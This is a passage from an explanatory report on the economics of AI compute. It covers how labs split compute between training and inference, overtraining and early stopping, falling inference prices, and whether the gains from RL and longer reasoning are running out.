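Even when a lab splits its total compute evenly between training and inference, the amount it uses on each task depends on the number of tasks. Suppose the exchange rate is 1 and the number of tasks rises tenfold. The lab can keep performance the same with the least total compute by using 3.2 times as much training compute and cutting inference compute per task by a factor of 3.2. Total inference compute then also rises 3.2-fold, so the split stays even. So a lab that expects more tasks does better to train its model more and use less inference compute on each task.

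### What the rule assumes

A lab has to choose its training run before it knows how many people will use the model. Suppose it plans for 100 units of training and 100 of inference at an exchange rate of 1, and demand turns out to be ten times higher. It then uses 1,100 units in total, whereas a lab that had forecast the demand correctly would have needed about 632. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an estimate that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the number of tokens the world's chips could serve is growing three- to fourfold. If demand grows that fast, a forecast that is one year out of date is too low by a factor of about ten.

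The rule also requires that the lab can still trade training compute for inference compute at the assumed rate, at least near its current split. This fails if the lab has already made its model as small and its answers as short as the job allows. More training then can't reduce inference any further, and inference may come to use most of the compute. Epoch AI considers this the most plausible way for its conclusion to be wrong. The trade can also fail in the other direction on tasks such as recalling facts, where longer thinking adds almost nothing and the lab can only improve results by training.

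Epoch AI also leaves out some effects it considers less important. Compute gets cheaper over time, so a FLOP of inference next year costs less than a FLOP of training today, which favours inference. The speed at which chips read their memory can limit text generation, which makes each FLOP of inference more expensive.

Finally, the lab must be able to move chips between training and inference. At least one lab does this within a single day. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), citing a person familiar with the matter, reports that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs.

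### Overtraining

The allocation rule does not say how to carry out the trade. The simplest method is to overtrain a smaller model, going beyond about 20 tokens per parameter. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, worked out how far to go. Where Hoffmann had fixed the training budget, they fixed the loss that the model must reach and looked for the size N and training set D that minimise

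6ND + 2NS

where S is again the number of tokens the model will process after training. With S in the formula there is no neat algebraic solution, so Sardana and colleagues solved it numerically.

In its main example, "Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal" considers a lab that wants the quality of a compute-optimal model with 13 billion parameters and expects the model to process 2 trillion tokens. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on more text instead saves 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, or 17% of the total compute for training and inference. If the lab wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and expects it to process 10 trillion tokens, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much text, which saves 28%. When a model will process far fewer tokens than it was trained on, the ordinary compute-optimal model is already close to the best choice.

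These calculations use the constants from the 2022 Chinchilla paper. The refitted constants of 2024 strengthen the case for a smaller model in the first example. Every model in the table reaches the same predicted loss and then processes 2 trillion tokens.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training (10²² FLOP) | Inference (10²² FLOP) | Total (10²² FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion (compute-optimal) | 0.26 trillion | 2.0 | 5.2 | 7.2 |
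| 7 billion | 0.58 trillion | 2.4 | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| 6 billion | 0.76 trillion | 2.7 | 2.4 | 5.1 |
| 4 billion | 2.1 trillion | 5.0 | 1.6 | 6.6 |
| 3 billion | 7.0 trillion | 12.5 | 1.2 | 13.7 |

The model that uses the least total compute has about 6 billion parameters and saves 29%. It is trained on roughly 125 tokens per parameter, and training and inference each use about half of the compute. Much smaller models use more compute overall because the amount of training text they need rises steeply. Below about 1.9 billion parameters, no amount of text is enough according to the formula, because the penalty for the model's small size alone exceeds the allowed loss.

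The formula might fail this far from the ratios that Hoffmann's team had tested, so Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters. Loss kept falling through the longest runs they tried, which reached 10,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 1,000 or fewer for the others. But formulas fitted only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter overestimated how much additional text would reduce loss, and none of their fitted curves described the smallest model's longest runs well. So the best model size in the example above is probably somewhat larger than 6 billion parameters.

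Developers had already adopted the practice. Meta trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, about 290 per parameter, and Google used 6 trillion for Gemma-7B, about 860 per parameter.

### Choosing the number of attempts as well

Sardana's calculation treats each request as a fixed number of tokens, so the lab can't improve an answer by using more inference compute. Roberts and colleagues removed this restriction in April 2026 by choosing model size, training data and the number of attempts k together. They minimise Hoffmann's loss formula with their extra term for repeated attempts, G/k^γ, subject to 6ND ≤ the training budget and 2Nk ≤ the inference budget. If the lab uses both budgets in full, making the model larger reduces both the text it can train on and the attempts it can make. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives

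αA/N^α = βB/D^β + γG/k^γ

Without the last term, this is Hoffmann's condition for the compute-optimal size. The last term penalizes larger models, so the best model is smaller than Hoffmann's. For example, the compute for one forward pass of the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla is enough for 70 attempts with a 1-billion-parameter model.

This reason for overtraining differs from Sardana's because it depends on the number of attempts per question rather than the number of questions. It would apply even if the model answered only one question.

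Roberts and colleagues fitted the formula to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. They took 85 of them from Porian's experiments and trained the other 21 on far more text per parameter. To test the formula, they fitted it to the 85 alone and predicted the results of the 21 overtrained models, with an average error of 2.8%. A second method, which predicts accuracy directly from the spread of difficulty among the questions, had an error of 8.4%. Both methods predicted somewhat better results than the models achieved, and both gave a much smaller optimal model size than Hoffmann's rule.

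At equal training and inference budgets, the best overtrained model beat the best compute-optimal one on all eight tasks. On a set of simple reasoning questions, a model with 37 million parameters, trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter, scored 57.9%, while one with 901 million parameters scored 18.4%. The advantage remained after fine-tuning, but the recommended amount of overtraining fell a little. This is consistent with earlier evidence that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune.

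The scores are pass@k, and the 37-million-parameter model had about 27 attempts at each question while the 901-million-parameter model had one. Some of the gap therefore comes from the extra guesses, which help only a user who has a verifier. Both scores were also close to zero on some tasks, such as 0.14% against 0.07% on a set of school science questions.

Extrapolating to large models is also risky, because Roberts and colleagues extend their forecasts to 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly 400,000 times the largest training budget in their experiments. They tested repeated short answers rather than long chains of thought, and small models may be worse at using long chains. The gpt-oss results suggest this, since the larger of the two models gained more from longer thinking on hard benchmarks. The formula also takes the training and inference budgets as given, so a lab can use it to choose which model to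 build but not how to divide its compute between training and inference.

### Stopping training early

A lab can also keep the model's size and cut the training run short, then make up the difference with extra attempts per question at inference. *FLOP-Efficient Training* (Amer, Dialameh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to decide when to stop. During training, a program fits a curve to the model's accuracy so far to predict its accuracy at the end of the full run. The program also tests the current version with a few attempts per question and estimates how many the model would need to match that prediction. Training ends if that number is small enough and the model stops improving for several checks in a row.

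An early version of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, had used 8% of the training compute. With eight attempts per question on the programming test HumanEval, it matched the finished model's single-attempt score. The saving was 85.5% after counting the compute used for the checks. These results again rely on pass@k, which counts a question as solved if any of k attempts is correct. The gains were much smaller when Amer and colleagues used a scoring model to choose among answers to mathematics problems. A version of another model with 10 billion tokens of extra mathematical training scored 53.8% when one correct answer out of 16 was enough, but 19.4% when the scoring model chose the answer. By comparison, the version with 50 billion tokens scored 15.1% with a single answer.

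Whether early stopping saves compute overall depends on how much people use the model. Suppose the lab does a fraction s of the full training run and each task then takes λ times the usual inference compute. If the fully trained model would have processed S tokens, the lab breaks even when the training it saved equals the inference it added:

(1 − s) × 6ND = (λ − 1) × 2NS, so S = 3D × (1 − s)/(λ − 1)

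Amer and colleagues use 6 instead of 3 because they assume a training token takes six times as much compute as an inference token. Under the usual rules of 6N for training and 2N for inference, the ratio is three, so the real limit is half of what they report. The table shows both limits for a model trained on 3 trillion tokens.

| Training done | Inference multiplier | Limit as published (tokens) | Limit with a ratio of three (tokens) |
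|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 8 | 1.54 trillion | 0.77 trillion |
| 20% | 16 | 0.96 trillion | 0.48 trillion |
| 40% | 1.2 | 54 trillion | 27 trillion |
| 20% | 1.2 | 72 trillion | 36 trillion |

For TinyLlama, which trained on about 2 trillion tokens, making eight attempts per question would use up the 92% of training compute saved by early stopping after about 0.8 trillion tokens. A popular model would pass that quickly. Early stopping makes more sense for a model that few people will use or that the lab will soon replace, while overtraining is usually better for heavily used models.

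### Recurring costs and falling prices

Ord points out that labs pay for longer thinking every time a model is used, and he expects this burden to last. If a lab spends $100 million on training to improve a model, the training cost per task is one cent over 10 billion tasks and a tenth of a cent over 100 billion. If the improvement instead comes from writing ten times as many tokens, every task costs ten times as much, however many users there are.

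In its February 2026 reply, Epoch AI accepts that the cost recurs but doubts that it stays high, because the price of a fixed capability falls by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold at an annual rate. If prices fell tenfold a year, a task that cost $50,000 when a model could first do it would cost $500 two years later.

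Prices are falling because labs train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, newer models reason more concisely, and better software and chips make each token cheaper. But the decline may slow, since models probably can't keep shrinking without losing general ability. Small models trained by imitation also tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work, so the price of reaching a given benchmark score may exaggerate the decline. A separate Epoch AI summary gives a range of 9 to 900 times a year, depending on the milestone, but such price trends are poor evidence here if they leave out reasoning models and their longer outputs.

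How much a lab or customer saves from falling inference prices depends on whether their workload is fixed. If the cost falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, serving a fixed workload forever costs about 40% to 60% as much as serving it for one year at the initial price. But a lab that always offers its newest model pays the initial price again with each release. Axios reports that usage is growing faster than unit costs are falling, so total spending keeps rising. Some of the decline in inference costs also comes from using more compute for training, as when a lab trains a smaller model to do the same work.

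### How labs actually split their compute

Company accounts usually separate inference from research and development (R&D), which includes much more than training. Epoch AI used press reports to estimate Anthropic's figures for 2025. It counted the reported $4.1 billion cost of training models as R&D compute and calculated an inference cost of $2.7 billion from revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%. Voronoi's *The Costs of AI Companies* gives comparable figures for two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai.

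| Company | R&D compute | Inference compute | R&D share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax | $0.14 billion | $0.04 billion | 78% |
| Z.ai | $0.18 billion | $0.01 billion | about 95% |

Anthropic's share matches the allocation rule at an exchange rate of 1.5. More recent figures show a larger share going to R&D. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of it went to R&D, and an estimated share of less than a third went to serving customers.

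This match with the rule depends on counting all R&D as training. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final training runs, the ones that produced released models, took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. The shares were 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, with wide margins of error. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. If Anthropic's share in 2025 was in the same range, the company spent $0.4 billion to $0.9 billion on final training runs and three to seven times as much on inference.

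Which figure to use depends on whether the experiments have to grow with the final training run. If they grow in proportion to it, they belong in the training total. If they would need the same compute whatever the size of the final run, the rule applies only to the final run, and Anthropic appears to devote well below the recommended share to training. The right figure is probably between the two, because some experiments test a particular design at increasing scale and others look for ideas that will improve many later models.

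These figures also measure spending, not FLOP. Denain and Wu note that experiments use chips less fully than final training runs, so a dollar of R&D probably buys fewer operations than a dollar of final training. R&D includes some inference too, for example when a model generates synthetic data or attempts tasks during RL.

Rapid growth also distorts the comparison, because a lab pays to train a model before it pays to serve it. Josh You of Epoch AI finds in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Suppose a lab spends the same amount on training each model as on serving it, but the serving comes six months later on average. If spending quadruples every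 year, it doubles in those six months, so at any moment the lab spends twice as much on training the next model as on serving the current one. Training would then make up two-thirds of the lab's spending, close to Anthropic's share in early 2026, even though each model's lifetime costs were evenly split. If growth explains the tilt towards R&D, the R&D share should fall towards one half when spending grows more slowly.

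## The argument that labs use up the cheap inference gains first

When a lab has divided its compute well, moving a little from one use to another gains nothing. In 2024 the leading labs were far from that point. They used nearly all their training compute on pre-training and very little on RL or on each question, so they could multiply both many times before the extra cost mattered. This suggests that reasoning models would bring a burst of fast progress, followed by a slowdown. The argument has four premises:

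1. Each equal gain in performance costs a constant multiple of the compute already in use.
2. In 2024, labs spent very little on each query and on RL compared with pre-training.
3. A lab can multiply a small sum quickly and cheaply, while a pre-training run ten times larger needs new data centres, more data and years of work.
4. Competing labs take the cheapest available gain next.

If all four premises hold, the gains from RL and longer thinking come quickly until each uses about as much compute as pre-training. After that, the compute for all three can grow only as fast as the lab's total compute. The premises come from several people, not all of whom expect a slowdown.

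### Who holds the premises

*On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an early 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, illustrates the constant multiple with made-up numbers. A model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Ord said in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that halving a model's remaining error takes a million times the compute. This matches Kaplan's exponent of 0.05 for pre-training, since a million to the power 0.05 is about 2.

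Noam Brown points out that training costs had grown rapidly while a ChatGPT query without reasoning still cost less than a cent. Amodei makes the same point about RL, writing that every company was spending so little on it that going from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* also says that o1's advantage over GPT-4o did not come from using a lot more training compute.

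The other two premises explain why labs turned to RL and inference when they did. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, describes two temporary limits on pre-training. Even the richest companies need time to build data centres, and researchers had found cheaper ways to turn compute into performance. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) describes one result, OpenAI's decision to concentrate on scaling post-training on a smaller model.

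Amodei called early 2025 a "crossover point", when several companies could produce good reasoning models because the new method was still cheap. He expected this to end as everyone scaled the method up.

Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, published when reasoning models were less than a year old, gives the clearest forecast of a burst. If RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, as it had between o1 and o3, it would catch up with the largest training runs within perhaps a year. Its growth would then slow to that of total training compute, about fourfold a year.

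The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* reports that the RL stage typically used 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP, while the largest training runs used more than 10²⁶, a gap of two to three orders of magnitude. If RL compute grew tenfold every three to five months, it would close that gap in 6 to 15 months. If it then grew fourfold a year, each further tenfold increase would take about 20 months.

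Brown is more optimistic. He accepts that inference started out cheap but thinks there is still room to push it much further.

### What RL costs as it grows

Ord's cost arithmetic shows why the same increase in RL can be almost free at first and very expensive later. Let r be RL compute as a fraction of pre-training compute, so total training compute is 1 + r times pre-training. If the lab increases RL tenfold and leaves pre-training alone, it multiplies the total by

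(1 + 10r) / (1 + r)

| RL compute before the increase (pre-training = 1) | Total before | Total after | Total multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.09 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 2 | 11 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 11 | 101 | 9.2 |

Ord suggests that OpenAI may have increased RL compute tenfold between o1 and o3, taking total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training amount. By his rule, that step would improve the model as much as tripling the tokens it uses on every task. Tripling the tokens would triple the cost of running the model, whereas the extra RL would raise the cost of training by only 9%. Once RL compute matches pre-training compute, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total training cost by 5.5 for the same improvement.

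A chart in xAI's launch video for Grok 4 suggested that the company had reached this point by July 2025. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind, and that they could afford perhaps one more tenfold increase before "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". He estimated that labs had already increased RL compute about a million-fold while at most doubling the cost of training, but that the next million-fold increase would multiply the total training cost by a million. Starting from parity, the formula gives a factor of about 500,000, which is also unaffordable.

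The arithmetic does not depend on Ord's disputed estimate of how much RL improves a model. If RL were twice as effective, the first steps would yield even more improvement for the compute they use, but the compute needed would still rise in the same way from one step to the next.

### An illustrative model of the burst

This example uses made-up numbers, except for growth rates close to those in Epoch AI's forecast. A lab's total compute budget grows fourfold a year. One item in the budget, such as RL, starts at 1% of the total and grows tenfold every four months until it equals everything else combined. After that, it grows at the same rate as the budget. Each tenfold increase in the item's compute adds 10 points to a test score.

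| Month | Total budget | New item | Everything else | Points gained from the new item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 10 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 20 |
| 12 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 23 |
| 24 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 29 |
| 36 | 64 | 32 | 32 | 35 |

The lab gains 20 points in the first eight months and only 15 in the next 28. Each tenfold increase still adds 10 points, but progress slows because the lab can't keep raising the item's share once it takes up half of the budget.

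The burst is larger when the item starts as a smaller share of the budget. An item that grows to 50% of the budget increases fivefold if it started at 10%, 50-fold if it started at 1%, and 5,000-fold if it started at 0.01%.

The table also shows that everything else stays flat between months 4 and 8, while the new item takes nearly all of the growth in the budget. Everything else starts growing again once the two are equal. An outsider who saw only pre-training compute might conclude that pre-training had stopped working, when the lab had just found a better use for its new chips for a few months.

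The model leaves out a lot, including delays in building data centres and plateaus in performance. In the model, the lab also stops at an even split, whereas a better-informed lab would stop wherever the two uses gave equal returns.

### How small the starting point was

The evidence supports the premise well for RL. The range The Decoder reports is 1% or less of the compute used in the largest training runs. It is 1% to 10% of the roughly 10²⁵ FLOP that Ord gives for the pre-training of models at the time, which is in line with his figures of 1.01 and 1.1.

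The premise is weaker for inference. A query cost less than a cent, but OpenAI answered so many that its total inference compute in 2024 was probably similar to its training compute. Using ten times as many tokens on every query would have multiplied one of the company's largest costs by ten. Ord makes this point about the first reasoning models, whose best results took about 30 times as many tokens as ordinary answers.

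So RL was a small part of the lab's budget, while longer thinking was cheap only on a few tasks at a time. A lab can extend longer thinking to every task only if customers pay for it or the lab gets more chips. As Forethought notes, OpenAI did find such customers, and charged ten times as much for access to the version that used the most inference compute.

### Equal gains and constant multiples

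Straight lines on logarithmic charts support the first premise over two to four orders of magnitude. Beyond that range, the premise may overstate the gains, because performance can level off. How soon it does depends partly on compute extrapolation, a model's ability to use more inference compute than it was trained to use.

The premise also describes one method at a time, but Amodei writes that labs keep finding improvements that shift the whole curve. In his example, an improvement that makes training twice as efficient lets the lab reach 40% for $5 million instead of $10 million. He says that labs regularly find small improvements of about 1.2 times, sometimes of about 2 times, and occasionally of about 10 times. He guessed that, with better hardware included, the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year.

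This strongly affects progress after a burst. If a lab triples its spending each year and gets four times as much from each dollar, it progresses as much as it would by increasing spending twelvefold at constant efficiency. It moves an order of magnitude up its curve in slightly less than a year. Amodei's figure is a guess about training and may not apply equally to RL, but a forecast based only on the number of chips would leave out most of this progress.

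He also argues that labs spend the savings on better models rather than keeping them, because more capable systems are so valuable. A constant cost multiple doesn't determine when a lab should stop spending. If solving 60% of coding tasks instead of 40% makes a model worth 20 times as much to customers, it is worth paying ten times as much for it.

### The slower route through pre-training

Pre-training compute takes longer to expand than RL compute did, but the gap is smaller than "years of work" suggests. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months, and a 100-fold increase, roughly one GPT generation, takes just under three years. Each tenfold increase in RL compute took a few months.

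Data may be harder to obtain than chips. According to Forethought's essay, the indexed web holds about 30 times as much unused text as a GPT-4-level model trains on, but much of it isn't good enough. Court documents show that Meta's Llama 3 team used LibGen, a pirated library of books, after failing to reach GPT-4's level without it.

People disagree about what GPT-4.5's weakness means for pre-training. Ord told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI had used about ten times GPT-4's compute and was disappointed with the result, which he sees as a real departure from the earlier trend. Transformer's article reports that many people in the industry expect pre-training to resume once the new data centres are ready. OpenAI's pre-training losses support the second view, because they kept falling with GPT-4.5 and have fallen faster since.

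The burst argument holds under both views, since it requires only that RL was the cheaper option at the time. But the views imply different things about what happens after the burst. If pre-training was held back only by a lack of data centres, it can then provide some of the gains.

### Which gain is cheapest

The fourth premise is plausible for companies in close competition, but "cheapest" has to include the compute an improvement uses after release. Suppose a lab's total inference compute equals its pre-training compute, and Ord is right that ten times the RL is worth as much as three times the tokens. If r is the lab's current RL compute as a fraction of its pre-training compute, then increasing RL tenfold adds 9r, in units of pre-training compute, while tripling the tokens on every task adds 2. RL therefore adds less compute as long as r is below 2/9, or about 22%.

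A lab that absorbs its own inference costs should therefore scale RL before it makes models think longer on every task. The claim that labs use up the cheap inference gains first is misleading in this respect. In practice, labs got the gains from RL and from longer thinking together, because RL also taught models to make good use of long chains of thought. The 22% threshold depends heavily on Ord's rule, and it rises if customers use the model more.

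Labs also can't take the cheapest gain unless they know about it. RL on long chains of thought might have been cheap well before o1, but labs had not yet worked out how to do it. Amodei says a new kind of scaling is added every once in a while. Each new kind can start its own burst from a small base, and the four premises don't imply that RL was the last.

### Larger tasks and the cost of a person

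Growing token bills look like evidence that labs are running through the cheap gains. But a bill can also grow because the model is doing more work. To tell the difference, it helps to compare the cost of running the model with what a person would charge for the same work. These figures are invented:

| Job | Cost of the model | Cost of a person | Model's cost as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short question | $0.01 | $1 | 1% |
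| Long project | $10 | $1,000 | 1% |
| Short question with far more thinking | $10 | $1 | 1,000% |

The model costs 1,000 times more for the long project than for the short question, but it is just as cheap relative to a person. Labs can keep increasing spending in this way for as long as models can take on longer jobs. Spending $10 on the short question, by contrast, uses up the gap between the model's cost and the person's, which labs can do only once.

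The preview version of o3 went well past this point on some of the ARC-AGI puzzles. Ord told 80,000 Hours that the model wrote as much text as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to solve a puzzle that his ten-year-old could solve in a couple of minutes and an online worker would do for less than $5. He also considered what would happen if inference alone had to supply the improvement expected from two GPT generations. Each use would cost about 10,000 times as much, so a system that might have cost $1 an hour would cost $10,000 an hour. If a person costs $100 an hour, the system stays competitive only through the first 100-fold increase.

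AISI's measurements suggest that ordinary growth in task length doesn't have this effect. AISI found that a task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens, so at a constant price per token, the model's cost relative to the person's stays about the same or falls by up to half.

Much of the recent growth in token use probably comes from larger tasks. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that long jobs by agents have grown rapidly since November 2025 and now account for most production inference traffic. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, values the agent use of OpenAI's researchers at the prices that outside customers pay. If that value kept doubling every month, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, and agents that cost 1% of a researcher's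 salary would cost more than the whole salary in less than seven months.

Even that might be worthwhile, because the spending should be compared with the cost of the work the agents do, which could be more than one researcher could manage. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) cites reports that some Apple engineers are allowed to use up to $300 of tokens a day, about 5 million output tokens with a leading model. It estimates that the average Meta employee uses about 1 million a day, which would cost about $60 at the same prices. If an engineer costs an employer $200,000 a year, or about $870 per working day, the Apple limit is about a third of the engineer's cost and the Meta average is about 7%.

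If the agents did exactly one engineer's work, Apple could raise its limit only threefold before the agents cost as much as the engineer. Neither company has published how much work its agents do, so we can't tell from their token spending alone how much of the gap is left.

### How fast chips raise the ceiling

After an initial burst, the growth of inference compute depends on how quickly the supply of chips improves. Counting FLOP understates this dependence, because generating text also relies heavily on memory. To produce a token, a chip must read the model's weights and the stored record of the text so far. Epoch AI gives the example of Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model with 1 trillion parameters, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. The weights take up 500 gigabytes and the rack can read 576 terabytes a second, so reading all the weights takes about 0.87 milliseconds. The rack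 can use one reading of the weights for all the users it is serving, but it must read each user's stored record separately.

A model processes all the tokens in a user's input at once, and the chip's arithmetic speed usually limits how fast it can do this. It writes the answer one token at a time, and memory speed is then usually the limit. Chips with faster memory can therefore serve more users even if their arithmetic speed improves less.

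*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) found that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic had grown 2.6-fold. The larger figure uses an index from *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) that includes memory and communication between chips. A tenfold increase takes 18 months at 4.6-fold a year, compared with 29 months at 2.6-fold.

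Software can also make inference more efficient. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that this raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2 when memory is the limit.

Longer tasks use up some of this growth. Epoch AI estimated how many output tokens per second the world's newest Nvidia chips could have produced with Kimi K2.6 at the end of 2025, for answers of 1,000 tokens:

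| Length of the input (tokens) | Output tokens per second, worldwide |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

The same chips generate only a fortieth as many tokens when the inputs are 16 times longer. Each token therefore costs more for an agent that keeps a long record of its work in its context, and such an agent also uses more tokens.

Supply also has to cover growth in the number of tasks. If capacity grows 4.6-fold and people give models three times as many tasks, average inference per task can rise only about 1.5-fold. Demand for tokens seems to be growing about tenfold a year, so prices for the largest models are likely to rise unless efficiency improves fast enough. Anthropic has already cut usage limits at peak hours, according to Epoch AI, which expects the largest models to go to valuable work such as coding while everyday users move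 to smaller ones. Even if average inference per task is limited, a customer with an important problem can still buy far more compute.

The 4.6-fold figure covers only one year. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. But according to Epoch AI, the amount added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, growth in the total will also fall towards 2.5-fold a year.

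The leading labs can outgrow the industry by taking a larger share of its chips, but not indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* projects another year of roughly fourfold growth for them.

### Training on the model's own inference output

A lab can also train its next model to directly give the answers that the current one reaches after long thinking. This replaces some of the compute spent on each query with compute spent once, in training.

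Suppose a good answer takes 100,000 tokens of thinking, and a lab wants its next model to need only 1,000. If one attempt in ten is good enough to keep, collecting a million good answers takes 10 million attempts, or a trillion tokens. Training on a million short answers adds less than 1% to that. The new model then uses 99,000 fewer tokens per task, so the lab saves as many tokens as it used after about 10 million tasks. Over a billion tasks, it uses 2 trillion tokens instead of 100 trillion. These numbers are made up, and they optimistically assume that the new model learns to do without the long thinking entirely.

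Forethought's essay describes how labs might get the training material. In mathematics and programming, a model can generate many solutions and keep those that pass a check. It could also draft essays, edit them several times and keep those with the most original ideas and fewest errors, although these qualities are harder to judge. A model could also grade text written by people, so that the lab can leave out the worst. These methods would ease the shortage of good data and so help pre-training grow again.

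The lab can then repeat the process, since the improved model produces better answers when it uses more inference compute. In AlphaGo Zero, each round consisted of 25,000 games between two copies of the current network, both using search. Training on those games produced a new network that was stronger than the old one alone, though weaker than the old one with search. Adding search to the new network then produced better games for the next round of training.

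AlphaGo Zero also shows the limits of this method, since even the finished network was far weaker without search. The program could keep learning without a person to judge its moves because Go has a clear winner. Progress is likely to be slower where answers are hard to check.

Even partial success reduces the number of tokens a model needs to solve a given problem. If a model learns to do with 1,000 tokens what used to take 100,000, its users can apply the other 99,000 to harder problems without paying more. The rapid gains from longer thinking can then partly repeat with each new model. The lab still needs compute to generate the training answers, so its total budget still limits these gains.

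### A one-time burst or true exhaustion

The argument is right to the extent that it describes a one-time burst. RL started from a tiny share of training compute, and a share that has grown from 1% to 50% cannot grow by the same factor again. A similar but looser limit applies to average spending on thinking per task. It could rise very quickly from less than a cent, but it cannot keep growing faster than the supply of chips, and it stops being worthwhile once it exceeds the cost of having a person do the task.

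The premises don't establish that the gains are truly exhausted, which would mean that further RL or inference compute is no longer worth buying. After the burst, both can still grow with the lab's total compute. Even if RL compute must increase a million-fold to match one GPT generation, as Ord estimates, growth of fourfold a year would achieve that in about ten years. The earlier correction based on Jones's measurements reduces the million to about 50,000, which would take just under eight years. If better methods doubled the RL slope, a thousandfold increase would be enough instead of a million-fold one, and that would take about five years.

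All three calculations depend on training compute growing fourfold a year for that long, which is doubtful. They also leave out better hardware use, improved data and whatever pre-training adds over the same period. Under any of them, scaling RL compute alone would bring slow progress, but labs can also draw on these other sources of improvement.

For individual tasks, even the burst may be far from over. Brown notes that safety tests typically run on budgets of less than $100, while a state could easily spend $10 million on inference. Anyone with a valuable enough problem, such as a search for a life-saving drug, could therefore spend 100,000 times as much as a typical test. How much of that extra spending would help depends on whether the model keeps making progress over that range. A limited supply of chips matters much less for one task than for a billion.

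## What the labs did from 2024 to 2026 and how forecasters read it

If labs take the cheapest gains first, pre-training compute should have stopped growing around 2024, while RL and longer thinking produced most of the progress. It should then have grown again once those two methods became expensive. This sequence fits OpenAI's models well but Google's badly. Much of the evidence is outside estimates, because the leading labs rarely say how much compute a model took to train.

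### Disappointing runs in late 2024

In late 2024, anonymous employees at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic told several publications that their next large models were falling short of expectations. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collects their accounts. OpenAI's model, code-named Orion, matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through training, but the finished model improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Google's next Gemini was progressing more slowly than its developers had expected, despite more data and compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus was behind schedule, and its performance was disappointing for its size and cost.

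Part of the problem was that the labs were struggling to find good text they hadn't already used. OpenAI trained Orion partly on text written by earlier models, but Orion turned out too similar to them. All three companies shifted their attention to fine-tuning and to using more compute at inference. In public, Altman said "There is no wall", and Amodei said he saw no sign of levelling off, though he added that progress could stop at any time.

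The scaling laws predict a smaller gain from GPT-4 to Orion than from GPT-3 to GPT-4. A full GPT generation meant about 100 times the training compute, while OpenAI was aiming for a tenfold increase with Orion, or half a generation on a logarithmic scale. The staff accounts don't show whether Orion's gain was smaller than predicted.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. OpenAI charged 15 times as much per input token as it did for GPT-4o, and 10 times as much per output token, according to *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model. The company's chief system architect said no single cluster had enough compute for the training run, so OpenAI spread it over several. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Sonnet 3.6.

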